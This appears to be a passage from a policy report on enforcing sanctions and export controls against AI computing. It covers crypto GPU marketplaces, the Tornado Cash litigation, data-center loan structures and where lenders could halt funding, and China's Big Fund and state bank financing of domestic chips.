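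The last step makes rentals on Akash easy to interrupt, because service ends automatically when the money runs out. Customers have paid with Akash's own token, AKT, or with USDC, a stablecoin that the American company Circle promises to redeem for one dollar. Akash's website has also accepted cards, which customers can use without owning any cryptocurrency.

On io.net, a GPU owner installs software that reports which GPU the machine has, and the network tests the machine. A customer chooses the chips' type, number and location and the rental period, then pays in advance by card, in USDC or in io.net's token. The company groups the chips into a cluster and pays owners after periodic checks that their machines are working. It therefore resembles an ordinary cloud provider, except that it owns no data centers.

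Render began as a service for 3D artists. The artist uploads a scene, and the network sends its frames to different machines according to their speed and reliability. The artist checks the results before accepting them. Jobs are priced in dollars, but the network destroys RENDER tokens worth the price of the job and issues new ones to the owners of the machines. Each machine can render a frame by itself, so consumer GPUs on home connections are adequate. Training a large model requires constant communication among chips, which Render's original design did not provide.

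### A public ledger and a bank

Akash's ledger reveals more about a purchase than a wire transfer does, and less about the buyer.

| | Bank transfer to a cloud provider | Lease on Akash |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the record | The banks, and officials with legal authority | Anyone |
| The buyer | A company name, with owners on file at its bank | A wallet address |
| What the buyer rented | Usually an invoice number | GPU model, quantity, price and duration |
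| How soon an outsider can see it | Often months later | Within seconds |
| Who can refuse the payment | Any bank in the chain | Only the chosen GPU owner, unless the issuer freezes the coins |

An investigator can often trace the address to a person, because most people buy cryptocurrency through an exchange, and exchanges in the United States and many other countries must identify their customers. If a developer funded 50 Akash wallets from one exchange account, anyone could see on the ledger that the money had a common source, and the exchange could identify the developer. Fifty ordinary bank accounts would leave no such public trail. The developer could break the trail by buying the coins from an unregulated dealer or passing them through a mixer, a service that pools many users' coins so that outsiders cannot tell whose are whose.

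Card payments make the blockchain less useful for tracing renters, because it shows a wallet funded by the website's operator instead of the renter's own. The operator and its card processor have more information about the renter, but their records are private.

Exchanges have to pass on the names of the sender and recipient with transfers of $3,000 or more. In 2020 FinCEN proposed lowering that threshold to $250 for transfers that cross the US border and stating explicitly that the rule covers cryptocurrency. It withdrew the proposal in November 2026, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The withdrawal makes little difference to large training runs, because $250 buys only about 100 hours on one H100.

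### Tornado Cash and the limits of a listing

The US Treasury has already tried to sanction blockchain software. Tornado Cash is a mixer that runs on smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. In August 2022 OFAC added its addresses to the blocking list, alleging that it had been used to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers.

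Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury in Texas and lost in the district court in 2023. In November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed. IEEPA's blocking power covers only property, which the judges reasoned must be something a person can own and keep others from using. Tornado Cash's developers had given up the power to change or withdraw the main contracts, so nobody could stop others from using them, and the court held that OFAC could not block them.

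The Treasury removed the listing in March 2025. In April the district court declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. A federal court in Florida had ruled the other way in a similar case in 2023, but the appeal ended without a decision after the delisting. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

The listing of Tornado Cash had an effect while it lasted. Circle froze USDC held at the listed addresses, and economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that use of the service fell immediately and stayed lower, although many people kept using it. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

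*Van Loon* would protect a GPU marketplace less than it protected the mixer. Holders of AKT can vote to change Akash's software, so the ruling on unchangeable code may not apply. The ruling also left OFAC free to block a foreign person's own coins, including a deposit waiting in escrow. If OFAC listed a developer's wallet addresses, no American GPU owner could lawfully rent to that developer. The developer could open a new wallet in seconds but would have to fund it, and investigators could watch the ledger for transfers from the old one.

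Sanctions are easier to enforce against companies than against code. Circle can freeze USDC at any address, and a 2025 US law on stablecoins requires issuers to be able to do so. OFAC could also act against an exchange that keeps supplying a listed developer. Firms in the United States that run the marketplaces' websites or process their card payments must obey American sanctions. An owner with GPUs in a warehouse also depends on electricity and internet companies, whatever currency its customers use.

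The remote-access rule adds pressure on GPU owners. An owner outside the United States who knows its customers only as wallet addresses cannot tell a chip seller who controls them. A seller that ships anyway could be presumed to know of a forbidden use. A small owner might reply that its machines could never reach 12 million TPP, which would be a good answer unless BIS treated everyone on the marketplace as linked. That argument has not been tested in the rule's first weeks.

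### How much computing the marketplaces have

Marketplaces have sometimes advertised far more GPUs than customers could rent. In April 2024, attackers registered large numbers of fake GPUs on io.net, apparently to collect rewards. After the company tightened its checks, its count of active connections fell from about 600,000 to 10,000. Even accurate totals for io.net and Render include consumer cards, which are much less useful for training than data-center chips.

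According to Akash's public statistics, the network had several hundred GPUs of various models in 2025, and customers spent roughly $1 million a quarter on leases. The run in the example would need about 18,000 H100s and cost more than $90 million a quarter. A developer could not have found enough chips for it on Akash, or hidden it there. Ordinary rental companies have far more GPUs, so they are the more important gap in enforcement.

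A developer using many small clusters also has to get them to train one model together. In ordinary training, every chip exchanges updates with the others after each step, over links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, lets each site train its own copy for hundreds of steps before combining the results. This cut communication about 500-fold in the original experiments.

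Other groups have since trained larger models this way. In November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. At that distance, the chips spent 83 percent of their time computing. Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) using machines connected by the ordinary internet.

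Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10^23 operations. That is around eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 used, but a two-hundredth as many as the run in the example. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized runs were about 1,000 times smaller than the leading ones. Decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, and leading runs about fivefold. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about five years, though 20-fold growth becomes harder to sustain as runs need more machines.

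Fifty rented clusters of 360 H100s would be a much better starting point than thousands of home computers, because the chips within each cluster would have fast connections to each other. There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a model with 10^26 operations this way. If someone did, BIS could argue that the software joining the clusters made them linked data centers, since the BIS definition includes "digitally-linked infrastructure". But each provider would see only its own 360 chips, a paid invoice and a periodic exchange of data with an outside server.

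## How data centers are financed and where sanctions could stop construction

A cloud customer can use a vague invoice to conceal what it is buying, but a developer that wants to borrow $1 billion for a data center has to show lenders the site, the building contract and the lease. Lenders also pay out the loan in stages, so an enforcer that learns about a project after work has begun may still be able to stop part of the money.

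### Equity, loans and bonds

A large data center often belongs to a special purpose vehicle, a company created to own one project and borrow against it. If the project fails, lenders can seize what the vehicle owns but usually cannot pursue the companies behind it. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes how big American technology companies use such vehicles. (The bank serves central banks and is unrelated to the Commerce Department's BIS.) Outside investors supply most of the equity, the owners' money, which is lost first if the project loses money. The vehicle borrows the rest privately. The technology company takes a minority stake, signs a long lease and may guarantee part of the project's value. The company's rent repays the debt, most of which stays off its balance sheet. Bankers told Insurance Journal (2026) that this structure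 is becoming the usual choice for AI data centers.

Banks commonly finance data-center construction with a loan that the owner replaces with longer-term debt once a tenant is paying rent. Bloomberg's *Banks Selling $3 Billion Debt for Meta's Prometheus Data Center* (2026) describes two loans with typical terms for a site in Ohio. They run for four years, with a possible fifth, and charge 2.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate. French, Japanese and Canadian banks arranged them. About 20 banks offered similar terms on an $18 billion loan for a New Mexico campus that Oracle is expected to rent, according to CNA's *Banks lend $18 billion for Oracle-tied data center project, Bloomberg News reports*.

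Once a building is finished and leased to tenants, its owner can sell bonds that are repaid from the rent, a process called securitization. DataBank (2026), an American data-center operator, borrowed $2.0 billion to build three data centers near Dallas that it had already leased to tenants, soon after raising $1.1 billion through a securitization.

Private credit funds, a newer source of financing, lend money from pension funds, insurers and other investors directly to companies, and usually keep the loans rather than sell them. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) estimates that the funds' outstanding loans to AI-related companies exceed $200 billion, up from almost nothing in the early 2010s, and could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

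### Deals in Louisiana, Texas and Johor

In October 2025, Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an American investment firm, formed a joint venture to own Hyperion, a campus that Meta is building in Louisiana. The funds took 80 percent and Meta kept 20. Meta (2025) estimated that the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections would cost about $27 billion to develop, so the chips are a separate expense. Morgan Stanley arranged more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity (Bloomberg, *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI*, 2025), which made equity less than a tenth of the package.

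Meta's lease initially lasts only four years, much less than the vehicle needs to repay its debt. To reassure investors, Meta promised to make a payment, up to a cap, if it leaves within 16 years and the campus is worth too little. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that this promise set off a bidding war among lenders. S&P rated the bonds A+, but they still paid 6.58 percent, close to what riskier "junk" borrowers pay. Fortune (2025) reports that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them.

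Investors relied on the tenant, so sanctioning the tenant of a project like this could frighten them even if nobody sanctioned the vehicle. Meta is an American company and an unlikely target, but a foreign landlord with a Chinese tenant could face this problem.

The data center in Abilene, Texas, depends more on banks. In May 2025, a group led by JPMorgan lent $7.1 billion for its second phase (Coen, 2025, *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development*). The loan covers a little under half of the $15 billion venture that the owners, Blue Owl, Crusoe and Primary Digital Infrastructure, formed for that phase. Oracle leases the campus, which is part of Stargate, a data-center program led by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle.

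The data-center operator AirTrunk borrowed $2.3 billion in July 2026 for a single site in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The loan came from 30 lenders, and the lead group included banks from France, Japan and Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *AirTrunk secures $2.97b green loan for Malaysia data centre*. The average share per lender was about $77 million. A bank with that much at stake has little reason to defy Washington, and its own government may complain if an American sanction causes the bank to lose the money.

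### Loans secured on chips

Specialist cloud companies also borrow against their chips. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, sets up a subsidiary for each large loan. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), dated May 15, allows one of these subsidiaries to borrow up to $3.1 billion to buy and install equipment. If the subsidiary does not pay, the lenders can take its equipment. They release the money as CoreWeave deploys the chips, an arrangement called a delayed draw.

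The interest rate depends heavily on who the customers are. The May loan relies on contracts with two large companies that lack investment-grade credit ratings, and CoreWeave pays 4.5 percentage points above the benchmark for overnight dollar borrowing. In March it secured a loan of up to $8.5 billion against a contract with one leading AI company, and the floating-rate part was priced at 2.25 points above the same benchmark. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that worked on the March loan, calls it the first chip-backed financing with an investment-grade rating. Blackstone's credit and insurance business was the anchor lender.

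Chips lose value quickly, so lenders want customer contracts to last as long as the debt, but they have begun to relax this condition. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) describes an August loan that lasts about five years, backed by contracts that average about three. For the loan's last two years or so, CoreWeave will have to renew those contracts or find other customers for aging chips. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a preprint on whether AI is a financial bubble, compares this kind of mismatch with the overbuilding of fiber-optic networks in the early 2000s, when the financing often failed before the cables eventually proved useful.

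*CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes CoreWeave telling investors in November that such loans can cover 70 to 100 percent of a deal's capital cost. The company does not plan to issue more unsecured debt at current yields. Customers can also provide money in place of lenders, and CoreWeave expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months. Alibaba's deposits at Megaspeed worked similarly, so a sanction that reached only banks would miss an important source of construction money.

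### How much each kind of builder needs dollar lenders

The largest American technology companies used to pay for most of their data centers from profits. Aldasoro and colleagues show that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle carried much less debt than other large companies, but that their free cash flow has recently fallen behind their investment. Their bond sales passed $100 billion in 2025. Without lenders, these companies would have to build more slowly, while CoreWeave might have to stop. US sanctions law does not reach these domestic projects, but sanctions could much more easily hurt a foreign company that copied CoreWeave's business.

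Gulf projects can draw on government wealth and local banks. Khazna, a data-center company owned by the Abu Dhabi AI group G42, obtained a ten-year, $2.6 billion facility in 2025 with backing from First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank. First Abu Dhabi Bank has also joined Citigroup and several European and Japanese lenders in a $1.9 billion financing for Pure DC, a London developer with sites in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. Pure DC had first tried to sell bonds, but banks offered better terms. EnterpriseAM's *Oaktree-backed Pure DC lines up USD 1.9 bn financing framework* (2026) describes both deals.

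Operators in Southeast Asia use both dollars and local currencies. In October 2026, Princeton Digital Group was seeking a three-year loan of up to $1.2 billion to build a campus in Johor and refinance older debt. The lead banks were British, Malaysian and Singaporean, according to The Straits Times (*Singapore's PDG seeks US$1.2 billion loan for Malaysia data centre*). STT GDC, a Singapore operator, has been discussing a loan of S$3.1 billion (about US$2.4 billion) priced from Singapore's benchmark interest rate, according to the same newspaper (*Singapore's STT GDC eyes $3.1 billion loan, adds to AI debt binge*). If banks lend in Singapore dollars and local contractors accept them, no payment needs to pass through New York.

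Chinese companies rent computing in the region, and the remote-access rule has made it risky for lenders to rely on their rent. A data center could lose that rent if BIS refuses it a license, so a bank that relies on the rent for repayment has to find out who the tenant's ultimate parent is and whether the landlord can replace the tenant.

Chinese technology companies are the least dependent on dollar lenders. In October 2026, Tencent sold $1.8 billion of dollar notes and 26 billion yuan ($3.89 billion) of yuan notes. It pays 6.1 percent on the ten-year dollar notes and 2.4 percent on the ten-year yuan notes, according to Global Times' *Tencent raises $5.7b, low-interest yuan bonds dominate amid global AI race*. Western banks, mostly American, coordinated the dollar sale. Chinese banks dominated the group selling the yuan notes, although The Standard's *Tencent markets dollar, dim sum bonds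 amid AI spending spree* (2026) also lists JPMorgan and HSBC in that group.

Tencent invested 96.3 billion yuan (about $14.4 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent draws strong demand for US$4.5 billion debt sale, defying AI scrutiny* (2026). The October dollar notes would pay for about three weeks of investment at that rate. If a sanction had blocked their sale, Tencent could probably have sold more yuan notes at a lower interest rate, because investors ordered several times the amount on offer.

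Alibaba raised $10.2 billion by selling shares in Hong Kong in August 2026 and is considering selling yuan and dollar bonds in 2027, according to The Standard's *Alibaba weighs offshore bond sale next year, Bloomberg reports*.

An enforcer may also struggle to tell which bond pays for which data center. Tencent said only that its October notes were for "general corporate purposes". Alibaba was more specific about its $3.2 billion convertible bond, which investors can exchange for shares, in September 2025. It planned to spend about 80 percent of the money on cloud infrastructure, including data centers, according to UDN's *陸科技大咖發債 騰訊、阿里巴巴、百度陸續出擊 外資搶購*. But Alibaba has many other sources of cash, so blocking that bond might not have stopped any particular data center from being built.

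American restrictions on investors would add little here, because they leave bank loans alone and Asian and European investors could still buy Tencent's bonds.

### Where a lender can interrupt a project

Lenders can learn a lot about the projects they finance. Before CoreWeave's May agreement took effect, the lenders' agent had to receive the customer contracts, the data-center leases, a financial model and documents identifying the borrower and its parent. The agreement also includes a list of purchase orders and a standard form for reporting on construction and installation. A bank that only forwards a payment to a server maker receives none of this information.

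Sanctions could first interrupt construction when the borrower draws on the loan. For each draw, the lenders have to advance money only if the borrower meets a set of conditions. Lenders holding more than half of the loan can waive a condition, but they cannot waive a government order that blocks the borrower.

The second safeguard is a sanctions clause. CoreWeave's subsidiary promises that it complies with sanctions, that neither it nor its directors are sanctioned, and that it will not use the loan for prohibited dealings with anyone who is sanctioned. The clause covers people and companies on American, Canadian, European, British and United Nations lists, and companies in which they own half or more.

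It is less clear that the clause would help against a company on the Entity List. The agreement's definition mentions US government lists of "designated Persons", but it applies to targets of economic or financial sanctions and trade embargoes, which lawyers usually treat as separate from export controls. A breach of the export rules would more naturally fall under the borrower's general promise to obey the law, which the borrower breaks only if the violation would seriously damage its business. A lender that discovered a modest illegal rental might therefore have no clear right to stop the next draw. An explicit export-control clause without that exception would close this gap.

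Once the chips are running, lenders have less control over the computing. Customers' payments go into an account, and the subsidiary must spend the money in a fixed order, starting with operating costs such as rent and electricity. Interest and principal come later, and the parent company gets what remains. The subsidiary keeps a reserve equal to three months' interest and one month's principal, which would soon run out if a sanction removed a customer. Lenders could then take the chips, but they would want to rent or sell them rather than switch them off.

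Insurance gives lenders another reason to stop funding. CoreWeave's subsidiary must keep the insurance its loan agreement requires, and large data-center loans generally include a similar condition. International insurance policies often excuse the insurer from paying a claim if payment would break sanctions law. A developer that lost its insurance could default even if its machines were working. But state-owned insurers in China or the Gulf could offer a replacement policy, and an owner with no lenders could go without insurance.

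Blocking refinancing comes too late to prevent construction, and an enforcer can do it only when the debt falls due. Tencent has about $22 billion of offshore notes, but only one dollar bond due in 2028 and no public bonds maturing in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent mulls over US$5 billion bond offering as AI push ramps up* (2026). A sanction could make the notes hard to trade, but that would hurt Tencent less than the investors who hold them.

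### A $1 billion data center

Suppose a foreign developer spends $1 billion evenly over 24 months to build a data center, about $41.7 million a month. It pays the first $300 million from equity, because lenders generally want the owners' money in the project before they lend, and borrows the remaining $700 million. The equity runs out after a little more than seven months. OFAC then blocks the developer, and its lenders comply with the sanctions.

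| Month of the sanction | Spent so far | Debt already drawn | Debt the sanction stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $250 million | None | $700 million |
| 18 | $750 million | $450 million | $250 million |
| 36 | $1 billion | $700 million | None |

At month 6, the developer has a partly finished building, no computing, and $50 million of equity left, enough for about five more weeks. At month 18, the project is three quarters paid for, and a new lender might find it attractive because $250 million would complete it. Once the equity has run out, the loan money that the enforcer can still block shrinks by $41.7 million for each month the investigation continues.

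By month 36, the data center has been running for a year, and a sanction can affect only its refinancing, rent, insurance and spare parts. If the developer took a three-year loan at the start, as Princeton Digital hoped to do, it would now need $700 million to refinance, assuming it had repaid nothing. A four-year loan like the ones for Prometheus would give it another year, or two with an extension. A sanction on its main tenant could stop the rent sooner. Export controls would stop spare parts more directly than sanctions, since a supplier ships them across a border.

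Spending on real projects is less even. Aldasoro and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the building accounts for a quarter of the cost and the computing equipment for three quarters. If the developer spends $250 million on the building over the first 18 months and $750 million on equipment in the last six, a sanction at month 18 would stop all $700 million of the debt, rather than the $250 million it would stop if spending were even. The developer would be left with an empty building. The best time to act may therefore be shortly before the equipment orders, when the site is large enough to notice easily. But the developer may have paid deposits by then, and if the tenant buys the chips, the landlord's lender would not be financing them.

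Blocking a loan delays a project only until someone else provides the money. For Prometheus, the banks aimed to line up all the lenders within about a month or two. A sanctioned developer would take longer, because it would have to find lenders willing to ignore the sanction. DataBank claims that its $2.0 billion loan, combined with power it had already secured, brought construction and delivery forward by about 18 months. If that is roughly right, losing a loan could seriously delay even a project with customers waiting.

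### Who would bear the losses

Lenders would lose least if the government acted early, because at month 6 in the example they have advanced nothing. If the government acted at month 18 and the site sold for half of the $750 million spent on it, the owners would lose all $300 million of their equity, and the lenders would recover $375 million of the $450 million they are owed, a loss of one-sixth. At month 36, the lenders would lose $200 million of $700 million, or more than a quarter, if the site sold for half its cost. Such a sale might also need OFAC's permission.

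Most of the people affected would have had no say in choosing the project. Universal Asset Owners (2026), a research site for long-term investors, describes private credit managers as the main outside financiers of computing, and those managers invest money for pension funds and insurers. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan also owns part of Princeton Digital. The effect on a diversified fund would usually be small. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, loans to AI-related companies make up about 5 percent of the average private credit fund. If such a fund lost half the value of those loans, it would lose about 2.5 percent of its loan portfolio.

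Some exposures are much larger than that average. Universal Asset Owners reports that the International Monetary Fund warned in April 2026 about fragile borrowers and several layers of hidden borrowing in private credit. The Bank for International Settlements notes that ordinary banks fund the vehicles, so losses at one vehicle could spread. Bloomberg counts more than $650 billion of AI-related debt worldwide since the start of 2025. After one sanction, lenders might demand higher rates from every data center with Chinese tenants, including those that obey the rules.

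The United States has previously retreated from a sanction that had wide effects. In April 2018, OFAC blocked Rusal, a Russian company that was one of the world's largest aluminum producers. Aluminum prices jumped and European manufacturers protested. OFAC repeatedly extended the deadline for customers and investors to end their dealings with the company, and it lifted the sanctions in January 2019 after Rusal's main owner gave up control. If the Treasury sanctioned a data-center developer, it could reduce similar damage by giving lenders time to withdraw, but the developer could use that time to draw more of its loan. A license that allowed repayments but forbade new draws would prevent this.

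### Could oil wealth or state banks replace the lenders?

Gulf governments and Chinese state banks could afford the $700 million in the example. Khazna's financing was almost four times as large. If price were the only obstacle, the developer would pay it. Borrowing $700 million at CoreWeave's May margin instead of its March margin would add about $16 million a year in interest.

To stop such a loan, Washington would have to threaten the new lender with secondary sanctions. The threat would matter to First Abu Dhabi Bank, which lends alongside Citigroup, and to a Gulf sovereign fund, which holds large American investments that the United States could freeze. Smaller banks with little dollar business would be harder to deter. Freezing a friendly Gulf government's assets over one data center would also be an extraordinary step, and its leaders might doubt that Washington would take it.

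A developer that finds new financing would still need chips. Construction firms in Johor can accept ringgit, and those in Abu Dhabi can accept dirhams, but importing advanced American chips into either place requires a license from BIS. If BIS refuses, a sovereign fund could still pay for the building, but the developer couldn't equip it with those chips. The export controls would then already prevent the computing, and the financial sanction would add little. The sanction would matter more if the developer had another source of chips.

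Replacing lenders for a whole region would be much harder than for one project. Moody's expects at least $3 trillion of data-center investment worldwide over five years, or about $600 billion a year. Some banks are already close to their lending limits for the sector. Crédit Agricole, which helped lead AirTrunk's Johor loan, had reached its cap and was trying to sell part of another data-center loan, according to The Straits Times. Gulf funds could rescue the projects they care about most but could not easily finance the rest. China's state banks are large enough to support a national building program, and they can lend to one in yuan within China.

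## Chinese state funds and banks that pay for domestic computing

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the "Big Fund", is China's main vehicle for financing its chip industry. It buys shares in chip companies with money from the Finance Ministry, state companies and, since 2024, the country's largest banks. The government created it in 2014 to reduce China's dependence on foreign chipmakers and has since added two successors, each larger than the last. Any sanction meant to limit AI computing on Chinese chips would have to affect this money or target something it cannot buy.

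### Three phases of the Big Fund

Each phase is a separate company with its own shareholders.

| Phase | Year | Size | Main shareholders | What it invested in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | Finance Ministry 36.5%, China Development Bank's investment arm 22.3%, China National Tobacco 11.1% | Chip design, manufacturing, packaging and testing |
| II | 2019 | 204.2 billion yuan | Finance Ministry and China Development Bank's arm, about 11% each, with many local government companies | Manufacturing equipment, parts, materials, design software and factories |
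| III | 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Six state banks 33.1%, Finance Ministry 17.4%, China Development Bank's arm 10.5% | Mostly other funds, including one for AI |

The details of Phase I come from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which had to describe the fund when buying a stake in a factory from it. SMIC's transaction report (2026) lists 16 shareholders at the end of 2025, including China Mobile and the investment companies of Beijing, Shanghai and Wuhan. Their percentages are shares of the fund's registered capital, which was cut from 98.7 billion yuan to 80.7 billion that December. The fund had raised another 40 billion by selling preferred shares, for an original total of 138.7 billion.

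Local funds and private equity added more than 500 billion yuan to the Big Fund's first phase and nearly 600 billion to its second, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu's *官宣!国家大基金三期成立,AI相关芯片或成为新的投资重点*. That is roughly three yuan for each yuan from the Big Fund, although some of those investors might have bought the same shares anyway. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China backs chipmakers as 'one team,' while Korean firms go it alone* lists SMIC, its rival Hua Hong and the memory maker Yangtze Memory among the recipients.

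Phase III has 19 shareholders, according to the registry data in TechNode's *China's Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024). State-owned commercial banks took part for the first time, and Law.asia puts their combined contribution at 114 billion yuan. China Daily (2024) reported that Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China and China Construction Bank each promised 21.5 billion yuan. Bank of Communications and Postal Savings Bank promised the rest.

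ICBC's *Announcement on External Investment* describes the money as the bank's own capital, payable within ten years, and calls the investment a way to "assume responsibilities of a big bank". ICBC's board approved it on November 30, 2023, but the bank did not disclose it until May 27, 2024, three days after the fund was registered. Agricultural Bank's filing (2024) gives the same approval date, and both banks say they waited because the parties had not yet signed. An enforcer reading stock-exchange filings would have learned of the banks' plans six months after they were approved, but years before the banks had to pay in full.

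Phase III invests largely through other funds. It began operating with 160 billion yuan of commitments, according to Li's *China's Big Fund Phase 3*. Most of that went into two subsidiary funds set up at the end of 2024. In September 2025, one of them agreed to invest up to 450 million yuan in a unit of the equipment maker Piotech that builds wafer-bonding machines. Outsiders know about the deal because Piotech is a listed company, and an investment in a private supplier might not have been announced.

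The three phases total 686.7 billion yuan, about $102 billion at the late-2026 exchange rate. Nvidia's data-center business took in slightly more than that in a single quarter.

### The AI fund, guidance funds and computing vouchers

In January 2025, Phase III and a Shanghai state fund manager set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund with 60.06 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running*. Nearly all the money came from Phase III. The new fund's registered business is equity investment and asset management, which gives it more freedom than a chip fund to back companies that develop models or run data centers.

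The central government also runs a venture capital guidance fund, which invests in smaller funds that choose the companies. Its three regional branches cover the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. By December 2025 they had signed preliminary agreements with 49 smaller funds and 27 projects, and the Shanghai government's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) mentions plans for 600 smaller funds. OFAC could easily list the three branches, but listing 600 funds would also require tracking their replacements, the problem Derek Scissors described with Hong Kong shell companies.

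State insurers and banks have funds of their own. China Life planned to contribute 4.999 billion yuan to a 5 billion yuan semiconductor fund (Li 2026, *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*). ICBC has launched an 80 billion yuan fund for semiconductors and other "hard technology" (The Standard, *China's ICBC launches 80 billion yuan technology innovation fund*). Bank of China promised in January 2025 to provide at least 1 trillion yuan to the AI industry over five years, mostly as loans.

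Cities issue computing vouchers that pay part of a company's bill for rented processing power. Shenzhen's 2024 AI measures offer up to 500 million yuan a year in vouchers for training models. The vouchers cover up to half of a contract, or 60 percent for a start-up, with a limit of 10 million yuan per company. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of computing vouchers in July 2025. Beijing subsidizes computing providers that buy Chinese-controlled AI chips.

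Vouchers matter more to start-ups than to leading developers. Shenzhen's limit is 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million. That is less than 1 percent of the $187 million that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost at American rental prices. American banks would not see these payments, and a foreign enforcer would gain little by stopping them.

### One yuan from a state bank to a data center

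The money ICBC invests in Phase III pays for a factory's capacity. A separate series of payments, starting with another loan, buys the chips for data centers.

| Step | Who pays whom | Currency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ICBC pays its share of Phase III's capital | Yuan |
| 2 | Phase III, through a subsidiary fund, buys shares in a chip factory | Yuan |
| 3 | The factory pays builders and equipment makers | Yuan in China; usually euros for Dutch machines and yen for Japanese ones |
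| 4 | A state bank lends to a data-center operator | Yuan |
| 5 | The operator pays Huawei for servers, and Huawei pays the factory for chips | Yuan |

The yuan payments settle through a system run by China's central bank, the yuan equivalent of Fedwire. None of them requires a correspondent account in New York. Step 3 requires foreign currency if the factory buys abroad, but dollars only if the seller insists on them, as an American equipment maker might.

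The state can also fund the banks themselves. In September 2026, ICBC and Agricultural Bank announced plans to raise up to 260 billion yuan by selling new shares. Agricultural Bank would sell its shares to the Finance Ministry and China National Tobacco, according to Xinhua's *Major Chinese banks plan A-share placements to boost core capital* (2026). ICBC would raise up to 100 billion yuan of the total, and its filing (2026) lists the Finance Ministry as a buyer that has promised not to sell for five years. The new capital is meant to strengthen the banks generally, but equity stakes like those in the Big Fund use up more of a bank's capital than ordinary loans do.

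Some deals are paid for entirely in shares, which leaves no money transfer for a bank to stop. In June 2026, SMIC completed its purchase of the 49 percent of its Beijing factory company that it did not own. It paid the sellers, Phase I and four Beijing investors, with 547 million new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan, according to *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026).

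SMIC and the funds have used dollars in the past. In May 2020, Phase II agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the Shanghai company that runs SMIC's most advanced production. SMIC kept its accounts in dollars at the time, but the parties could have written the same contract in yuan.

The Chinese state finances chip factories and also provides much of the demand for their chips. Some of the Big Fund's shareholders buy these chips for their data centers. China Mobile, which owns 5 percent of Phase I, ordered nearly 8,000 AI servers in 2024 for about 19 billion yuan, almost all built around Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips.

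### Domestic chip output by 2026

China reports AI chip production in money and does not publish a count of the chips its factories make. Sales revenue from manufacturing AI-related chips rose 67.7 percent in the first eight months of 2026, according to tax data in *Expansion of China's Chip Supply Offers Value to World* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times. SMIC's revenue rose 19.4 percent in the first half, to 38.6 billion yuan. Chip exports doubled to $216 billion in seven months.

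Most of that money has little to do with AI accelerators. The exports include memory and ordinary chips, some of them made in foreign-owned factories in China. The commentary also cites a sevenfold rise in profits at 186 listed chip companies, to 160.5 billion yuan. The memory maker CXMT earned 77.6 billion yuan, so if the total includes CXMT, nearly half of it came from one company selling memory during a worldwide shortage.

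Estimates of China's AI chip supply come from outside its government and conflict. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. The research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei AI cards shipped in China in 2025, roughly half of the 1.65 million from all Chinese brands. Stockpiled chips may explain part of the gap. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that Huawei had used intermediaries to obtain more than 2 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon inside its chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Sales of Huawei chips therefore overstate what Chinese factories produced.

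Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, around twice its 2025 output. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations forecast that Huawei's total 2026 production would provide about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

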